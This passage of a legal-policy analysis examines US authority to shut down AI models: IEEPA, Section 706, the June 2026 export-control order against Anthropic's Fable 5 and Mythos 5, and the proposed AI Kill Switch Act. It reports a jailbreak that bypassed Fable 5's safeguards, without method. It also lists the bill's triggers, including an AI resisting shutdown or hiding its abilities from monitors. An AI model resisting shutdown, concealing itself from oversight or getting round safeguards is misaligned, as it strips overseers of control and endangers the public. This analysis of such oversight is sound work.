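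The holding does little to undermine a halt order directly, because a halt order is a prohibition and IEEPA's text includes the word "prohibit". The Court also described tariffs as different in kind from the powers that IEEPA does grant. But it wrote that those powers cover "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". That description would weaken a president's case for using them domestically, because a developer is not engaged in foreign commerce when it serves a customer in Ohio.

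The three justices who applied the major questions doctrine also thought it significant that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. An order to stop Americans from using an American product would also lack precedent under IEEPA. It is less clear how much the doctrine now matters. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that it looks "more tenuous" after the ruling, while Del Terzo's *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (2026) considers its future far from settled. A developer challenging such an order would probably not need the doctrine, because IEEPA's foreign conditions are explicit.

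### Banning the foreign users

The test order, as written, is therefore probably beyond IEEPA, because most American users have no foreign connection that the government could point to.

A president could also halt a model with a narrower order. Suppose the president declared an emergency over foreign hackers who were using the model and prohibited the developer from providing it to any foreign national. Hackers abroad are a foreign threat, and a foreign customer's subscription is plausibly property in which a foreign national has an interest. The ban could also cover foreigners living in the United States. A developer that did not know its users' nationalities could safely comply within a day only by switching the model off for everyone, as the export-control order of June 2026 showed.

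This approach has two weaknesses. The Berman Amendment would give the developer a serious argument for an injunction, and the shutdown would last only until the developer could work out which users the ban covered. It might restore access for government agencies and large American companies quite soon, and for individuals once it had checked their identities. The ban would be more effective against a free service with millions of anonymous users than against one that sells mainly to businesses it already knows.

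### Two powers in Section 706

Section 706, codified at 47 U.S.C. § 606, does not require a foreign connection. It has separate rules for radio and wire communications, which people often treat as one when they call it an "internet kill switch".

| | Subsection (c): radio | Subsection (d): wire |
|---|---|---|
| What the president must proclaim | War, threat of war, public peril, disaster or "other national emergency"; also available to preserve US neutrality | A state or threat of war involving the United States |
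| What the president may close | Radio stations and some devices that emit electromagnetic radiation | Any facility or station for wire communication |
| When the power ends | No fixed limit | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress so resolves |

Under either subsection, the president may also suspend or amend the Federal Communications Commission's rules, or let a government department take over the facilities. An executive order delegates these powers to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but only after the president has made the necessary proclamation.

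Subsection (c) is easier to trigger. The Center for American Progress calls its bounds "quite broad" and points out that smartphones emit electromagnetic radiation. A writer in the libertarian magazine Reason describes it as giving the president "full control" over the country's electronic regulatory system. Both descriptions fit the power to suspend rules, which extends to "any or all stations or devices capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations". But suspending the rules would not take a model offline, because a developer does not need the commission's permission to run one.

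### Is a server a "device"?

The power to close things is narrower. Apart from radio stations, it covers a device that can emit radiation "between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles" (10 kHz to 100 GHz) and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Server processors run at a few gigahertz and give off faint radio noise, so a server probably meets the frequency requirement, as does almost anything else with a computer chip.

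The navigational requirement is much harder to meet. Congress added this language in October 1951, during the Korean War, to cover radio facilities that "might be useful to an enemy for navigational purposes". An enemy pilot can steer toward a strong radio signal, but nobody could navigate by a server's stray emissions from five miles away.

The Institute for Law & AI considers a more inventive reading, in which the president could close data centers that run AI systems "capable of aiding navigation". Most leading models could qualify, since they can read maps and give directions. The grammar allows this reading because the text requires the device, not its signal, to be suitable as a navigational aid. But the reading would make the frequency range and the five-mile distance pointless, and it is unrelated to why Congress wrote the provision. The institute doubts that courts would apply the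 subsection to AI and considers such a use unlikely.

The institute also writes that presidents have never used subsection (c). That may be true of the 1951 wording, but the official notes to the statute list an executive order on the "use and control of radio stations" from December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Using the subsection to stop a computer program, rather than to control radio in wartime, would be new.

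A president could still shut down any radio equipment at a data center, such as a satellite link. This would achieve little, because large data centers mainly rely on fiber-optic cables, which subsection (d) covers.

### Closing the wires

Subsection (d) fits the technology better. It dates from January 1942 and came out of a bill that the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) endorsed eleven days after Pearl Harbor. The Communications Act's definition of wire communication includes signals sent by cable and the facilities that go with them, so it almost certainly covers the cables that connect a data center to its customers. The government could argue that it also covers the data center, which receives users' messages and sends replies. A developer would answer that its servers are for computing and that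 somebody else's network carries the messages.

The president would first have to proclaim a state or threat of war. This might not be difficult with forces already in action abroad, as in the operations against Iran now disputed in Congress, and courts would be reluctant to second-guess the proclamation. It would be harder to explain why that war required taking an American model offline, unless the enemy was using it.

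Even then, subsection (d) would be a clumsy way to carry out the test order. It lets the president close facilities but not order a company to stop offering one product, and closing the facilities would take the developer's other models offline too. It would be more precise for a government department to take control of the servers and turn off only that model, but officials would need the developer's engineers to show them how.

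If the government takes control of a facility, it must also pay the owner "just compensation", in an amount that the president determines and Congress has to appropriate. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest. The compensation clause mentions only "use or control", so an owner whose facility the president closes may get nothing under the statute. That owner would have to argue that the closure was a taking of property under the Constitution.

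The penalties for disobedience are mostly small. A person who willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $1,000, a year in prison, or both, and a company faces a fine of up to $5,000. If the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, the maximum rises to $20,000 and 20 years. The company fine is too small to worry a large AI developer, but its executives might worry about going to prison.

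### The argument over an internet kill switch

Most of the debate about Section 706 has concerned the internet as a whole. A 2010 Senate committee report on a cybersecurity bill took the broad view that the president could already use the section to take over wire communications and shut down a network. Jessica Rosenworcel, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, later warned that the old law could allow an internet shutdown in the United States. The law professor David Opderbeck, who examined whether the 1934 act contained a hidden kill switch, was more skeptical of the broad reading.

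For AI, the broad view is more persuasive under subsection (d) than under subsection (c). If the president can close a network in wartime, doing so would also cut off every AI service that depends on it. That does not mean the president can shut down a single model and leave the rest of the network running.

Members of both parties have tried to narrow the law. In 2020, Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to limit communications shutdowns to imminent and specific threats. The same year, Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, proposed the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act with two Democratic senators. They worried that a president could use a vaguely defined emergency to cut people off from news and from each other, and that Congress would have little chance to object in time. Neither bill became law, and subsection (c) is unchanged in a recent release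 of the U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* title.

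## The June 2026 export-control order that took two models offline

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models, and Anthropic withdrew both for everyone within hours. The department used export-control law, a standing system of trade licenses rather than an emergency power. The case still matters because a government order halted deployed models. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial model already in wide public use.

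### From voluntary review to worldwide shutdown

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Trump had dropped plans for a 90-day review after industry leaders objected, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Under its terms, the order's section on frontier models did not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

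On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed some of those safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

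Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to have a license to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents. Some of Anthropic's own staff were in that group. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

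The department relaxed the ban in two steps. Reddie (2026) reports that on June 26, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. On June 30, the department lifted the controls on both models after 18 days, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

In under five hours, the letter achieved in practice what the test order requires, although it never forbade Anthropic to serve Americans. Such a letter, like a ban on foreign users under IEEPA, would have less effect on a developer that already knows who its customers are.

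### Two accounts of the same day

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He said that a partner both sides trusted had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when the administration asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on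 a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026).

By Anthropic's account, the government gave it little information to respond to. A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government had helped to test the safeguards before release. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every developer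 would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

The two sides agree that, before the letter went out, officials wanted the models offline and Anthropic did not take them down. They disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and outsiders have to rely mostly on Anthropic's evidence because the government did not publish its own. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the response was "way out of line" with what the researchers had found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one flaw, but reported that every other model the company tested could do the same. Anthropic still trained a new filter to block the behavior, even though this meant refusing more coding requests that were harmless.

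### The law behind the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on a single company, in private and without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The Anthropic letter was unusual because it covered every foreign national in the world.

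It cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users or serve military intelligence purposes in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for finding such a risk. But the firm knows of no precedent for applying the provision to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

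The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It suits a worldwide restriction better, but the department had never used it before, according to an expert cited by Dawn. In a June 18 letter, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether the department had first completed the interagency and public notice process that § 4817(b)(2)(B) requires. They also asked who would decide when to restore access and by what criteria (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

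Kessler answered in July that "is informed" letters do not need the interagency review that license applications get. That may be true of letters under § 744.22, but it does not explain how the department could skip a process that Congress wrote into § 4817. The department seems to have relied on § 744.22 to issue the order quickly and on § 4817 to make it broad, and a court might not have let it combine them.

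### What counts as an export

Whichever provision applied, the department could only restrict an export or a transfer. Sending controlled technology abroad plainly counts as an export, and so does releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Anthropic might have been exporting: the weights, dangerous outputs, and access to the running model.

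The weights fit most easily into the rules, because anyone who has them has the technology. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that these employees could include the researchers needed to fix the problem. The department also has no standing control on weights. The Biden administration created one in its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

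The argument about outputs relies on the regulations' definition of "technology", which includes information needed to develop or use other controlled items. If a model gives a foreign user working code for a cyberattack, that answer might itself be controlled technology, and the user has received it. This is probably the government's best theory for some answers, but it does not easily justify banning the whole model. The letter named the models rather than any type of output, and did not identify the controlled items that the outputs would help someone build. A blanket ban would make sense on this theory only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides dispute.

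The remaining reading, access, is the only one broad enough to cover what the letter did. The department would have to show that answering a foreign user's question "releases" the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out.

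The department could reply that AI models are different because of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on many of another model's answers. Foreign developers could use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. But the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though programmers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying should matter more for AI models.

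In January 2026, the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. A bill that has passed only one chamber is weak evidence of what current law means, and the bureau's own opinions would be harder for the government to rebut. A court that reached the question would probably have ruled that ordinary access was not an export.

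### Published software and the encryption cases

Export controls generally do not apply to published software, under 15 C.F.R. § 734.7. Harvard Law Review describes this as a plausible defense for Anthropic, since Fable 5 was open to the public. The defense seems weaker than the argument about access, because customers could use the model but not obtain a copy. The exception would be much more helpful to a developer that had published its model's weights, so export-control law may be least useful against open-weight models, which are the hardest to recall.

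A related argument comes from the First Amendment and the encryption cases of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but the export rules required him to get a license first. In 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no review by a court. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000, another appeals court agreed with the law professor Peter Junger that source code is protected speech, but did not decide whether the rules were valid. A trial judge had rejected a similar challenge by the engineer Philip Karn in 1996.

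The precedent is therefore weaker than its reputation suggests. Tech Policy Press even draws the opposite lesson from that period, that the government can control intangible code. The Anthropic letter had some of the flaws that troubled the Bernstein panel, since the department had published no criteria for imposing or lifting the ban. But Bernstein wanted to publish code that other people could read, whereas Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells access. The encryption cases would probably help a researcher who wanted to publish a model more than they would help a company that wanted to keep serving one.

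### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic obeyed and negotiated, and the first lawsuit came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked a judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Its complaint described Fable 5 as "integral" to its platform and argued that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). (IEEPA would have been a shakier basis still, in Harvard Law Review's view, because of the Berman Amendment.)

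Legion dropped the suit after the government lifted the ban, so no court has decided whether access to a model is an export. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, argued that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". The outcome suggests the government could use the same doubtful power again without losing in court, as long as it ends each ban before a judge can rule.

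### The case against the order and the case for it

Much of the criticism concerned the process. The department published no standard and gave Anthropic no hearing, and the company learned of the restriction in a private letter. In August, a letter published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026) raised concerns about "process, transparency, and strategic effect". Some Republicans also had doubts. Representative Keith Self asked Kessler whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

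Critics also objected that the government had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. That could justify treating Anthropic differently, but it does not answer the company's claim that the jailbreak had unlocked nothing beyond what other models could do. Sacks denied that the order was linked to the dispute, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the process was inadequate even if the evidence was sound and nobody acted out of spite.

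More than 80 security specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. They worried that the ban would hurt the people it was meant to protect, because defenders use models like Fable 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, said that Chinese models with fewer safeguards would probably catch up within months, and that US export controls cannot stop anyone from using those models.

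The main defense of the order is that officials faced a grave risk and had run out of other options. They say they spent hours asking Anthropic to act. The voluntary framework did not exist yet, and no statute clearly let them recall a model. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is highly critical of the administration, says that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The ban ended once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, which shows that the problem was fixable but not whether the model could safely have stayed online in the meantime.

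### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill that Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced on July 23 would replace this sort of improvisation with an express power, at least for some emergencies. These are the main terms in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026):

| Question | Answer in the bill |
|---|---|
| Which models? | Those whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million |
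| Which companies? | Those that offer such a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| What triggers an order? | Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction; unintended conduct by the AI that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; an AI hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring; or loss of control |
| Who decides? | The secretary of homeland security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
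| How can the company appeal? | To the secretary within 48 hours, and to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $20 million a day for violating an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations |

The secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown, and would have to report to Congress. Asking the secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order. Unlike an export control, such an order could cover American users directly, so the bill could authorize the test order if one of the triggers had occurred.

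The bill would probably not have authorized the June order. It deals mainly with AI systems that misbehave on their own, and it applies only after an incident has happened. A person getting past a model's safeguards does not obviously qualify. The bill also would not stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter in such a case. It implies that existing law provides no clear power over runaway AI, but it does little about the weaknesses that the Anthropic case exposed.

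An opinion piece in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, compares the shutdown capability the bill would require to a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found a serious flaw. The comparison seems exaggerated. The bill would let the government order a shutdown but not carry one out itself, and Anthropic has shown that a developer can already turn off a model it hosts. The article's stronger objections are that revenue and computing cost are crude measures of danger, that CISA would have wide discretion, and that the bill exempts incidents during structured testing, the kind that had alarmed lawmakers. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it "dangerously unclear" who would use such powers, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

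Congress has not passed the bill. Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants it to pass before the current Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Fairer procedures, or informal licensing

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, has put more emphasis on procedure. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado proposes that the government confidentially tell a developer about a jailbreak, set a deadline for fixing it, and escalate only if the fix fails. The developer would get written notice and a right of appeal. Before restricting a US model, officials would have to show that the dangerous ability was not already available from open or foreign models. Unless there was a credible risk of catastrophe, they would first try narrower measures, such as limiting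 access to vetted users. Maldonado notes that the government limited access in this way when it let about 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again.

The administration could adopt many of these rules without new legislation, so the proposal suggests that existing law lacks fair procedures as much as it lacks power. Maldonado still wants Congress to act, because a later president could discard rules that rest on executive policy alone. Rasser goes further and calls for a new review agency with its own emergency powers, which assumes that export-control law is the wrong tool altogether.

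The administration has instead relied on its voluntary framework, which it reportedly finished in early August but did not publish. The Center for American Progress argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then waited until July for approval to launch it broadly. The center wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. It worries that a president could otherwise use secret approvals to reward allies or demand changes to a model's output.

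If the critics are right, the government may not need a law that would survive in court. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".
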